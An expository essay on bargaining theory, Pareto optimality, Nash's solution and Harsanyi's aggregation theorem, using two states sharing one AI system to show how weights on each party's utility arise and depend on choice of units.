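# Weighted Bargaining, Weighted Utilitarianism and the Protection of Weak Parties

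## Utility, Pareto optimality and bargaining: the background

Bargaining theory, which grew out of economics and game theory in the middle of the twentieth century, studies how parties with different aims can settle on one joint decision. Weighted utilitarianism is an ethical theory that multiplies each party's utility, a measure of how well that party fares, by a weight and ranks outcomes by the total. Under fairly mild assumptions, any efficient compromise between several parties also maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, so the same formula can describe both a negotiated deal and a moral verdict.

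Suppose two states, Large and Small, will share one AI system. Large has most of the money, chips and engineers, so if the two haggled, Small would get little. Someone proposes that the system give Small's interests more weight than Small could win through its own power. Is this just a fairer bargain, or has the proposer adopted a moral theory, meaning a general account of which outcomes or acts are right and why, which also covers choices nobody has faced yet?

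Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, start from a case in which individuals, companies or states consider obtaining one agent together and want to know "how much" it will prioritize each of them. They call these parties principals, the usual word for those on whose behalf an agent acts.

States have begun to pool AI resources. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory whose shareholder will be a consortium of states. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the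 launch document does not specify how those hours divide between the states, and an advisory committee will help write the rules for allocating public resources. A research laboratory is very different from a single AI agent acting for several parties, but if computing time runs short, somebody may have to decide whether population should affect its allocation, since Germany has more than a hundred times as many people as Luxembourg.

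### Utility functions and their scales

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent one party's preferences, including its preferences over gambles. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such numbers exist. The party must be able to compare any two gambles, and if it likes a first gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it must like the first at least as much as the third. If it ranks one outcome between two others, it must be indifferent between the middle outcome and some gamble over the other two. Finally, mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, must not change which of them it prefers. A party that meets these conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

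An interviewer could find the numbers. Suppose Small's officials care about three outcomes: no access to the AI system, access at night, and full access. The interviewer assigns 0 to no access and 1 to full access, then asks the officials what chance of full access, with no access otherwise, would be exactly as good to them as certain night access. Their answer alone determines the utility of night access, so an answer of 60 percent gives it a utility of 0.6.

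The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, however. If the interviewer had set no access at −40 and full access at 60, night access would have come out at 20, and the ranking of gambles would have stayed the same. Nash (1950) gives the general rule in *The Bargaining Problem*: if *u* represents a party's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a*. Changing *b* moves the zero of the scale, and changing *a* alters the size of the unit. This is much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, except that two states' utility functions, unlike two thermometers, don't measure the same thing.

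An example from Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates the problem. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the EU while it joins. In the first version, the EU's utility is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*. In the second, the EU's utility is doubled to 2(1 − *t*) and the candidate's is unchanged. Only the scale of the EU's utility differs, so both versions represent the same preferences, and Nash's bargaining rule picks a tariff of one half in both. Maximizing the sum of the utilities, however, gives different results. In the first version the sum is 1 at every tariff, so there is no reason to choose one tariff over another. In the second it is 2 − *t*, which is highest at a tariff of zero, the EU's favorite outcome.

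A weight of 2 therefore means nothing until somebody has fixed the units of utility. Giving Small a weight of 2 has the same effect as giving it a weight of 1 and doubling all its utilities. Anyone who wants Small to count double must first say how to compare the two states' utilities. They might convert both states' gains into money, set each state's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, or judge directly how much the outcomes matter to the people who live there. These methods can give different results, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does not specify which to use.

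Working only with utilities also discards information. *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two parties who want one indivisible prize. If either would receive a dollar by winning, Nash's rule gives each an even chance in a lottery. The odds stay even if one would receive a dollar and the other ten, because under the rule a tenfold difference is only a difference of units. Anyone who thinks the larger sum should matter has to bring in a comparison from outside the rule.

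### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Each policy that the shared system could follow gives the two states a pair of expected utilities, which we can plot as a point with Large's utility on the horizontal axis and Small's on the vertical. The available choices include lotteries between policies, and the feasible set contains every point that these choices can produce. If one policy gives (12, 0) and another gives (0, 6), a fair coin toss between them gives (6, 3), and other odds give the other points on the straight line between the two. Allowing lotteries therefore makes the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Nash also assumed that the set is bounded and includes its edge, so that there is always a best point.

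Kıbrıs illustrates convexity with a couple who cannot choose between the park and the movies and agree to toss a coin. Critch and Russell make the equivalent assumption for an AI agent: it can pick one of several policies at random at the outset and follow that policy from then on. This assumption is mathematically harmless but more questionable in politics, since a state that has lost a coin toss for control of an AI system may not feel bound by the odds it accepted beforehand.

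The disagreement point consists of the utilities the parties get if the talks fail. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the "status quo". As Kıbrıs points out, it differs from all other points because any single party can bring it about by refusing to sign, while an agreement needs everyone's consent. A party thus has no reason to accept less than its disagreement utility. Nash put the zero of each party's scale at this point, which leaves only the units arbitrary.

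The disagreement point is also where much of the parties' power enters the theory. If Large could build a decent system alone, it has less to lose by walking out and can hold out for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the political philosopher Brian Barry, reports an objection along these lines: if the disagreement point reflects the parties' relative strength, bargaining leaves very little room for solidarity with the weak and produces only "justice as mutual advantage".

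How serious this is depends on what one wants a bargaining theory for. Nash meant his to describe what rational bargainers should expect to get. Kıbrıs also presents another reading, in which a bargaining rule is advice of the kind an arbitrator might give. A rule that favors the strong may accurately predict what Large and Small will sign, but an arbitrator who awards the same terms must justify them to Small.

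### Pareto optimality and weighted sums

An outcome is Pareto-optimal, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Critch and Russell use this strong version. Nash uses a weak version, which excludes an outcome only if some alternative would make *every* party better off.

Weak and strong Pareto optimality differ when one party can gain without anyone else losing. Suppose the system can give Large anything up to 4 and Small anything up to 3, regardless of what the other receives. The point (4, 1) is then weakly Pareto-optimal, because Large can't get more than 4. It is not strongly Pareto-optimal, because (4, 3) gives Small more and Large the same. A negotiator for Small should care about this difference, since a weakly Pareto-optimal deal can deny Small a gain that would take nothing from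 Large. Strong Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee fairness either. If every concession to Small would leave Large worse off, then giving Large everything is Pareto-optimal in both senses.

A weighted sum multiplies each party's utility by that party's weight and adds the results. With a weight of 1 for Large and 2 for Small, the point (6, 3) scores 12 and the point (8, 1) scores 10. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 5 and 10 would give the same ranking. Moving the zero of either party's utility scale adds the same constant to every outcome's score, so the ranking stays the same. Changing the unit of one party's scale can change the ranking unless that party's weight is adjusted to cancel the effect. The same formula appears in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about whole rankings of risky prospects, a theorem widely known as an argument for utilitarianism.

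### What a weight can express

If an official announces that the shared system gives Large a weight of 1 and Small a weight of 2, the announcement could mean quite different things.

The weight of 2 on Small's utility could be a conversion of units. If Large's utilities run from 0 to 10 and Small's from 0 to 5, the weight only gives both scales the same range. It then favors neither side, at least according to those who think the two states' best outcomes should count equally.

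The 2 could record Small's power. Perhaps Small owns the only factory that makes some essential part, and held out until Large gave way. In that case a fire at the factory would lower the weight Small could win next time, although the interests of its people would matter as much as before. (Power also appears in an unequal version of Nash's rule, where Kıbrıs reads a number attached to each party as its bargaining power. That number is an exponent, though, and should not be confused with a weight in a sum.)

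The 2 could instead express a judgment that a benefit of a given size is worth more if it goes to Small, say because its people are poorer. Anyone who makes this judgment needs a way to compare the size of benefits across the two states. They also have to stand by it when Small has no leverage, when a weight based on power would shrink.

Real proposals mix different grounds for weighting the parties. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a draft plan for several countries to jointly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Votes follow equity, and the United States gets 52 percent. Forethought justifies this share on grounds of feasibility, because the United States already dominates AI and would probably do so without the project too. This weight is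 openly based on power. But the plan also reserves 10 percent of the equity for all countries in good standing, a status that requires them to stop training frontier models of their own. Half of this is divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. Forethought defends sharing benefits with outsiders mainly as an incentive not to steal the technology or race to build their own, and adds that sharing is fairer. Equal shares per country and equal shares per person are competing notions of equality, and a small state gets far more when shares are equal per country.

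A share of the votes also differs from a weight in a sum of utilities. With 52 percent of the votes under a simple majority rule, the United States could settle most questions alone, and the other members' interests would count only as far as it chose to consider them. For major decisions, which include the aims and values that developers train into the system, the plan requires two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The same 52 percent gives the United States only a veto over those decisions, so no single pair of weights describes both arrangements.

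### Large and Small in numbers

Return to the two states and write their utilities as (Large, Small), with *x* for Large's and *y* for Small's. Assume that they agree about the facts and assign the same probabilities to everything. (Principals who disagree about the facts call for a different framework, negotiable reinforcement learning.)

In one decision, the feasible set is a quarter of a disc with a radius of 10, containing every point with *x*² + *y*² ≤ 100 and with *x* and *y* at least 0. The disagreement point is (3.5, 0), because without a deal Large builds a weaker system of its own and Small goes without. Every point on the arc from (10, 0) to (0, 10) is Pareto-optimal in both the strong and the weak sense. Since the arc bulges outward, a party that has nearly everything can raise the other's utility a lot by giving up a little of its own. Starting from (10, 0), Large can give up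 0.1 and raise Small from 0 to about 1.4. A compromise also beats a coin toss between the two ends of the arc, because the toss gives an expected (5, 5) and the states could have (7, 7) instead. Large will refuse anything below 3.5, so Small can get at most about 9.37.

In another decision, the feasible set has a flat edge. It is the triangle defined by *x* + 2*y* ≤ 12, again with *x* and *y* at least 0, and its corners are (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 6). For example, a single large computing job could serve either Large's project or Small's, with lotteries filling in the rest of the triangle. Anywhere along the sloping edge, Large loses two units for each unit Small gains.

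The rate at which the two states trade utility in the triangle depends on the units, so it doesn't show that Small is harder to satisfy. If we measure Small's utility in units half the size, so that *y*′ = 2*y*, the triangle becomes *x* + *y*′ ≤ 12 and the states trade one for one. We must then rescale the quarter-disc in the same way, because a weight chosen for one decision has no definite meaning in the other unless each state's unit is the same in both.

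## Why Pareto optimality leads to weighted sums

Suppose Large and Small settle on (8, 6) in the quarter-disc. Some weighted sum reaches its maximum at exactly this point, even though nobody in the talks mentioned weights. Every other Pareto-optimal point in a convex feasible set also maximizes some weighted sum. This result is easy to confuse with Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which ends in the same formula but concerns a ranking of all the lotteries a society might face and needs much stronger premises.

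### The weights behind a single outcome

The result about single outcomes has a short geometric proof. On the graph of the two states' utilities, the region above and to the right of (8, 6) contains every point, feasible or not, that would be better for both states. None of these points is feasible, because (8, 6) is Pareto-optimal.

The shaded region and the feasible set are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line can separate them. (With three parties the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.) The line has to pass through (8, 6), since that point belongs to the feasible set and is also the corner of the shaded region.

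The line has the equation *ax* + *by* = *c*, and the feasible set lies on the side where *ax* + *by* is at most *c*. Since the point (8, 6) is on the line, it maximizes the weighted sum *ax* + *by* over the feasible set. Neither weight can be negative. If *a* were negative, moving right from a point in the shaded region would eventually bring *ax* + *by* below *c*, which would put us on the wrong side of the line. The same reasoning applies to *b* if we move up. Geometers call a line that touches a set without cutting into it a supporting line, hence the term "supporting weights".

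In the quarter-disc, the supporting line at (8, 6) is the tangent to the circle, which is perpendicular to the radius. The weights are therefore in the ratio 8:6, or 4:3, and the line is 4*x* + 3*y* = 50. The weighted sum 4*x* + 3*y* is 50 at (8, 6) and slightly lower at nearby points on the arc: about 49.4 at (7, 7.14) and 49.1 at (9, 4.36). At the ends of the arc, it is 40 at (10, 0) and 30 at (0, 10).

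The ratio 4:3 is the exchange rate between the parties' utilities at (8, 6). If Large gives up a very small amount of utility there, Small gains about four thirds as much, so with weights of 4 and 3 the loss and the gain cancel out. Closer to (10, 0) on the arc, the same sacrifice would bring Small more, and the supporting weights favor Large more heavily. On this arc, a better deal for Large always goes with a higher relative weight for Large.

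We can learn little from these weights about how anyone reached the outcome. An arbitrator who wanted to make the smaller of 3*x* and 4*y* as large as possible would also choose (8, 6), where both equal 24, without adding the two states' utilities. Diffractor's LessWrong post *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* calls such a weighted sum a post-hoc interpretation, and values the proof as a way to work out "how much everyone matters to the social utility function". That description is fair if a social utility function exists, but the arbitrator in this example doesn't have one that is a weighted sum, and the calculation still gives weights of 4:3.

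### Zero weights

The proof allows one weight to be zero, and maximizing a sum with a zero weight guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. In the earlier example, Large can have anything up to 4 and Small anything up to 3. With weights of 1 for Large and 0 for Small, the points (4, 0), (4, 1) and (4, 3) all score 4, so a system that maximized this sum could leave Small with nothing, even though this wouldn't benefit Large.

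Strictly positive weights rule this out. A point that maximizes the weighted sum must be strongly Pareto-optimal, because any feasible point that gave one state more and the other no less would have a higher sum. This gives Small a real but modest safeguard. A weight of 0.001 is enough to guarantee Small every gain that leaves Large no worse off, but it guarantees very little else.

Positive weights also have a drawback. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that some Pareto-optimal outcomes maximize no sum in which all the weights are positive. One is the point (10, 0) in the quarter-disc. If Large gives up 0.1 there, Small gains about 14 times as much. If Large gives up only 0.001, Small gains about 141 times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as the sacrifice shrinks. Some tiny sacrifice by Large will therefore raise the sum if Small's weight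 is positive, however low, so (10, 0) maximizes the sum only when Small's weight is exactly zero.

Mathematicians call Pareto-optimal points without this problem "proper". *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) defines a Pareto-optimal point as proper if any party's possible gain is at most some fixed multiple of the largest loss to another party.

We can still approach (10, 0) with positive weights. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the best point on the arc is about (9.95, 1.00), and with weights of 1 and 0.01, it is about (9.9995, 0.10). In 1953 Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved that every Pareto-optimal point is the limit of points that maximize positively weighted sums. With two parties, every such limit is also Pareto-optimal, but with three or more it may not be. Che and colleagues describe a three-party example in which these maximizing points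 converge to an outcome that another feasible outcome beats.

Che and colleagues solve this by maximizing in rounds. In the set where Large can have up to 4 and Small up to 3, a first round with a weight of 1 on Large and 0 on Small leaves all the points that give Large 4. A second round with any positive weights then selects (4, 3). They prove that an outcome is Pareto-optimal exactly when it remains after a finite series of such rounds, with no negative weights in any round and strictly positive weights in the last. In the quarter-disc, the first round leaves only (10, 0), because no other point gives Large 10.

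A single round with positive weights is enough if the system chooses from a finite list of policies and lotteries over them. The feasible set then has flat edges and corners, like the triangle, so the exchange rate between the parties can't grow without limit.

### Corners, flat edges and missing lotteries

At a corner, many different lines can touch the feasible set without cutting into it, so there are many supporting weights. At the corner (12, 0) of the triangle, Large gets everything. If Large's weight is 1, Small's can be anything from 0 to 2. With a weight of 1.9 for Small, (12, 0) scores 12 and (0, 6) scores 11.4. An observer who sees only the outcome can't tell whether Small's interests had no weight at all or nearly twice the weight of Large's.

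On a flat edge, the weights do not determine a single outcome. With weights of 1 and 2, every point on the triangle's sloping edge scores 12, from (12, 0) through (6, 3) to (0, 6). If Small's weight drops slightly below 2, only (12, 0) is best, and if it rises slightly above 2, only (0, 6) is. No weights make (6, 3) the unique best point. If the two states wrote the ratio 1:2 into a treaty, they would still have to agree on a point along the edge.

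Finally, the proof depends on lotteries to make the feasible set convex. Suppose the two states refuse to gamble and have only three policies to choose from. The first gives the computing job to Large, which yields (12, 0), and the second gives it to Small, which yields (0, 6). The third splits the machine and wastes some capacity, which yields (4, 3). Each policy is Pareto-optimal among the three. But (4, 3) has at least as large a weighted sum as (12, 0) only if three times Small's weight is at least eight times Large's, and at least as large a weighted sum as (0, 6) only if three times Small's weight is at most four times Large's. Both conditions hold only if both weights are zero, so split access maximizes no weighted sum, although many negotiators would find it the natural compromise.

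Once lotteries are available, split access is no longer Pareto-optimal. A lottery with a 40 percent chance of (12, 0) and a 60 percent chance of (0, 6) gives an expected (4.8, 3.6), which is better for both states.

### Harsanyi's theorem about whole rankings

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered someone who ranks social outcomes from a moral point of view, often called the moral observer in later literature. The observer's moral ranking covers every lottery over the possible outcomes and may differ from their private preferences.

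The aggregation theorem has three premises. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so a utility function represents them. The observer's ranking satisfies the same conditions, so a utility function *W* represents it. The observer also respects agreement among the individuals, which in the 1955 version means that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. These premises imply that *W* is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

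The "society" can be almost any group with a collective decision to make. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, lists the EU deciding for its member states and an AI agent acting in the interest of a group of humans, but warns that in quite a few of the listed cases it is far from obvious whether the theorem applies. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses a slightly altered Pareto condition to derive a weighted sum for an AI that serves many people.

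Much depends on the second premise. Suppose the observer ranks lotteries by the smaller of 3*x* and 4*y*, as the arbitrator did, but with *x* and *y* now standing for expected utilities. In the triangle, (12, 0) and (0, 6) both score 0. A coin toss between them gives expected utilities of (6, 3), which score 12, so the observer prefers the toss to either of its results. An expected-utility ranking can't do that, because if two outcomes are equally good, any lottery between them is exactly as good as they are. Anyone who thinks it fairer to toss a coin for the computing job than to hand it to Large has a reason to reject the premise. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967.

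The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's results do not extend to cases where the probabilities are not given, which matters when principals have different beliefs.

### How the Pareto condition fixes the signs

Harsanyi's 1955 condition, which economists call Pareto Indifference, is so weak that it permits negative weights. Hänni gives the example of an observer whose utility is *minus* the sum of everyone's utilities. This observer prefers whatever makes people worse off, but still satisfies the condition, because the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is.

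In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato summarizes the economist John Weymark's account of what stronger conditions achieve. Under Semistrong Pareto, if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the observer. We can then choose weights that are all zero or higher, which excludes malice but still allows the observer to ignore Small completely. Strong Pareto adds that if at least one individual also strictly prefers the first lottery, so does the observer. We can then choose weights that are all strictly positive.

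Harsanyi himself moved toward the strong condition. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, a footnote in his 1955 paper already suggested a strong version, his 1977 book used an intermediate one, and the full strong condition appeared in 1992.

The theorem still holds approximately if the observer only nearly respects agreement. Nascimento allows the observer to go against a unanimous judgment as long as the difference in the observer's utility is never more than some amount *ε*. The observer's utility for every lottery is then within *ε*/2 of a weighted sum plus a constant. If the observer's scale runs from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.05. However, relaxing Strong Pareto in the same way does not guarantee that every weight is positive, for much the same reason that (10, 0) has no positive supporting weights.

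### Why the observer has to add

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with hardly any algebra. Their example involves two people and some fruit, but it works equally well for two states and an AI system. Suppose each state can have no access, night access or full access, whatever the other has. Both states set the value of no access at 0 and of full access at 1. Night access is worth 0.5 to Large and 0.6 to Small.

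The observer also needs a scale, with "no access for either" at 0 and "full access for both" at 1. Suppose the observer rates full access for Large alone at 0.3 and full access for Small alone at 0.7. How good is night access for both on this scale?

Imagine two coin tosses. The first decides whether both states get night access or neither does. The second decides which one of them gets it. Each state has an even chance of night access under either toss, so each is indifferent between the two, and by the Pareto condition so is the observer. To the observer, the first toss is worth half the value of night access for both states. The second is worth half the value of night access for Large alone plus half the value for Small alone. Night access for both must therefore be worth the sum of the two separate values.

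It remains to find those values. Large is indifferent between night access and a 50 percent chance of full access, and if Small gets nothing either way, Small is indifferent as well. By the Pareto condition the observer rates night access for Large alone at 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. By the same reasoning, night access for Small alone is worth 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Night access for both is worth 0.57, which is the weighted sum of 0.5 and 0.6 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. (Repeating the argument for full access shows that the observer's two ratings had to add up to 1.)

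Adding the two states' interests follows from the rules of probability and the Pareto condition, and was not assumed at the outset. A critic can, however, object to the comparison of the coin tosses. After the first toss the two states always have the same level of access, and after the second they never do. An observer who cares about equality might prefer the first for that reason alone, but the Pareto condition forbids this because neither state prefers one toss to the other. Some philosophers and economists therefore accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain and reject it for gambles.

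The proof assumes that any level of access for Large can be combined with any level of access for Small. A shared system might not meet this assumption, since giving one state full access could rule out full access for the other. Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption in his proof but did not state it until 1992. The theorem holds without the assumption, although the weights may no longer be unique.

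In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) write that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, and they give one of several proofs that avoid the assumption. Suppose four policies give Large and Small the utilities A = (10, 2), B = (4, 6), C = (8, 3) and D = (6, 5). A fair toss between A and B gives expected utilities of (7, 4), and so does a fair toss between C and D. Both states are indifferent between the tosses, so the observer must be too. The observer's utility for D must therefore equal the utility for A plus that for B minus that for C. Because the other three policies determine D's utility, we can set D aside. That leaves three equations with three unknowns (two weights and a constant), which have a solution whatever utilities the observer gives A, B and C. The same weights and constant then give the correct utility for D. With more policies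 or parties, Peitler and Schlag keep setting policies aside in this way until the equations have a solution.

This argument doesn't determine the signs of the weights. Hänni uses a separating hyperplane, the same tool that produced the supporting weights of (8, 6), to show that under Semistrong Pareto the weights can all be zero or higher. Nascimento also treats the theorem as a search for supporting weights, but for a convex set of utility *differences* between lotteries rather than a set of outcomes. People probably conflate the two results partly because they share this mathematics.

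### When the weights are unique

The tariff negotiation that Kıbrıs describes shows that the weights need not be unique. The EU's utility is 1 − *t* and the candidate country's is *t*, so their interests are exactly opposed. With a weight of 1 for the EU and 2 for the candidate, the weighted sum is 1 + *t*. With weights of 1 and 5, it is 1 + 4*t*. Both sums rank every lottery over tariffs in the same way as the candidate's own utility function, even though that function gives the EU no weight.

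To exclude such cases, economists add a condition called Independent Prospects. It requires that for each party there are two lotteries such that the party prefers one of them and everyone else is indifferent. The tariff negotiation does not satisfy this condition, because any change that matters to one side matters to the other. The triangle example does, because (2, 1) and (2, 3) differ only for Small, and (1, 2) and (3, 2) differ only for Large. When the condition holds, the weights are unique except for a common factor. *Uniqueness of the weights in Harsanyi-type theorems* (Amarante 2017) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness.

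Even then, the weights are unique only for a given choice of units, because keeping the same ranking after a change in Small's unit requires an offsetting change in Small's weight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always build the weights into the scales, so that the observer simply adds the utilities. Someone who reads "equal weights" in the terms of a shared AI system should therefore ask how the drafters chose the units.

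### One set of weights for every set of preferences

Amartya Sen objected that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem depend on the utility functions. The theorem starts from one fixed list of utility functions, called a profile. If Small's preferences changed after an election, the theorem would still give weights, but they might differ from the old ones. A utilitarian instead chooses the weights first, normally equal ones, and then applies them to whatever preferences people have.

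*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) answers this with a multi-profile version, which concerns a rule that produces a social ranking for every possible profile of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. It keeps the expected-utility and Pareto premises and adds a version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the rule's ranking of two lotteries depends only on the utilities that the parties assign to those two. Under these premises, if at least three basic outcomes can be mixed freely, the same weights must apply to all profiles. The weights are unique up to a common factor, and their signs depend on the Pareto condition as before.

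Mongin first shows that only the utility numbers can matter. If one lottery gives the states utilities of (8, 6) under today's preferences and a different lottery gives them (8, 6) under tomorrow's, the rule must treat the two alike, so a single ranking of pairs of numbers determines all the social rankings. He then shows that this ranking itself satisfies the expected-utility conditions, so it must order the pairs by a weighted sum.

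In Harsanyi's version, doubling Small's utilities changes Small's weight but not the ranking. Mongin's multi-profile version fixes the weights, so the same doubling can change the ranking. The utilities must therefore contain some information about how large Small's gains are compared with Large's. Mongin shows that if rescaling one party's utilities must never affect the ranking, the Pareto and independence conditions allow only a dictatorship, in which one party's strict preferences always prevail. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, obtain a similar theorem by holding the parties' preferences fixed and varying only the utility functions that represent them.

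One more condition makes the weights equal. Anonymity requires that the social ranking stay the same if Large and Small swap utility functions. Under this condition a rule can't give Small a weight of 2 just because it is Small. To justify unequal weights, the designers would have to give up anonymity and point to some other difference between the states, such as poverty or population. (Whether even an equally weighted sum of such utilities deserves the name utilitarianism is disputed.)

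Equal weights still require a common unit. Peitler and Schlag's axioms, which include anonymity, supply one by setting each party's worst alternative at 0 and its best at 1. In one version, the worst and best come from the options currently available, and in another, from all the alternatives conceivable in the setting.

The choice of unit can determine which policy is judged better. Peitler and Schlag imagine a monopolist who charges students $20 and adults $35. If the law required a single price, both groups would pay $30. Consumer surplus, which is buyers' gain measured in money, would fall from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and rise from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults. Measured in dollars, the single price is better by $11,250. But if each group's surplus is measured on a scale from 0, when it buys nothing, to 1, when the good sells at cost, the students' figure falls from 0.25 to about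 0.06, while the adults' rises only from 0.25 to about 0.33. With the same number of people in each group, separate prices are better on this scale. The second method in effect gives a dollar of student surplus about six times the weight of a dollar of adult surplus, although its inventors describe it as treating everyone alike.

### An outcome or a commitment

Suppose again that Large and Small have agreed on (8, 6), and that an observer has worked out the supporting weights of 4:3. The two states have chosen one point in one feasible set. They haven't ranked anything else or promised anything about the next decision. If they face the triangle next, they are free to settle on (6, 3), whose supporting weights are 1:2.

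An official who adopts a ranking of the kind Harsanyi described, with weights of 4:3 and the same units throughout, is committed to giving the whole computing job to Large, because Large's corner of the triangle scores 48 and Small's scores 18.

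## The weights implied by a bargaining solution

The supporting weights at (8, 6) are 4:3 no matter how Large and Small arrive there. Given the feasible set and the disagreement point, a bargaining theory predicts which point they will reach, so it also determines weights, even if nobody calculates them. For Nash's theory, the best known, a short formula converts the parties' bargaining positions into weights and back.

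### Nash's solution and its axioms

A party's gain is its utility minus its disagreement utility. The Nash solution is the feasible point with the largest product of gains, among the points where no party loses. In the quarter-disc with a disagreement point of (3.5, 0), the point (8, 6) gives Large a gain of 4.5 and Small a gain of 6, for a product of 27. Nearby points on the arc have slightly smaller products, about 26.5 at (7.5, 6.61) and 26.3 at (8.5, 5.27).

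Nash started from conditions that an agreement should meet, rather than from a product of two states' utilities, which has no obvious meaning. He imagined two bargainers who are highly rational, know each other's preferences and have equal bargaining skill. *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) lists his conditions as four axioms. The agreement must be weakly Pareto-optimal. Changing the zero or unit of a party's utility scale must not change what the parties agree to. If the feasible set and disagreement point would look the same with the parties swapped, both parties must get the same utility. If some options disappear but the agreed point and the disagreement point remain, the agreement must stay the same (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

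To prove that these axioms lead to the product, Nash set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point and chose units in which the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) toward such a point would raise the product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line *x* + *y* = 2. If the whole square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1). Cutting the square back to the feasible set removes only irrelevant alternatives, so the agreement is still (1, 1).

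Critics have mostly objected to the fourth axiom. Nash defended it by arguing that if two people would agree on a point from a larger set of options, they should be willing to rule out some of the others in advance. But an option that nobody takes can still affect a party's bargaining power. If a new law forbids any arrangement that gives Large more than 8, the Nash solution stays at (8, 6). Large then gets the most the law allows, and Small gains nothing from the loss of Large's best options. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) proposes a milder axiom, which requires the same choice only if removing options leaves each party's highest attainable utility unchanged. The rules that satisfy it still maximize a weighted product, but their outcomes can respond to shifts in bargaining power.

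### Unequal bargaining exponents

Nash read the symmetry axiom as an assumption of equal bargaining skill. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dropped it in 1972, and so did Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*. Without it, the parties maximize

(*x* − *d*₁)ᵅ × (*y* − *d*₂)ᵝ

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the disagreement utilities of Large and Small, and *α* and *β* are their bargaining exponents. Only the ratio of the exponents matters, so economists usually make them add up to 1. In the triangle with a disagreement point of (0, 0), exponents of 0.8 and 0.2 give Large 80 percent of its maximum of 12 and Small 20 percent of its maximum of 6, or (9.6, 1.2).

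One possible source of unequal exponents is the replication in Kalai's title. If four delegates with Large's preferences and one with Small's bargain as equals, Large's gain enters the product four times and Small's enters once, which gives exponents of 0.8 and 0.2. Anbarci and Sun review several other sources. In 1986 Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky studied parties who take turns making offers and dislike delay. As the time between offers shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches an unequal Nash solution whose exponents depend on how patient each party is. In other models, a random draw determines who makes the next offer, and each party's exponent is its probability of being chosen.

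An exponent also guarantees a party a minimum share of the largest gain it could make, which a weight in a sum does not. Anbarci and Sun consider a lottery that each party wins with probability equal to its exponent, and whose winner may choose any outcome that leaves the other no worse off than without a deal. They prove that the unequal Nash solution always gives both parties at least their expected utility from this lottery, and that no other rule satisfying the independence axiom does so. Small is therefore sure of at least a fifth of its largest possible gain with an exponent of 0.2, but gets nothing in the triangle with a weight of 1.9 to Large's 1.

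### Converting exponents into weights

Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing its logarithm, *α* log(*x* − *d*₁) + *β* log(*y* − *d*₂). If a small step changes Large's utility by Δ*x* and Small's by Δ*y*, the logarithm changes by approximately

*α*Δ*x*/(*x* − *d*₁) + *β*Δ*y*/(*y* − *d*₂).

Because the feasible set is convex, states at the Nash solution could take a small step straight toward any other feasible point. The step can't increase the logarithm, which is already at its maximum, so the expression above must be zero or negative. The full move to the other point is a multiple of that step, so the expression must be zero or negative for it too. So no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than the Nash solution when the weights are *α*/(*x* − *d*₁) and *β*/(*y* − *d*₂). For any number of parties, a party's supporting weight is proportional to its exponent divided by its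 gain, *αᵢ*/(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*).

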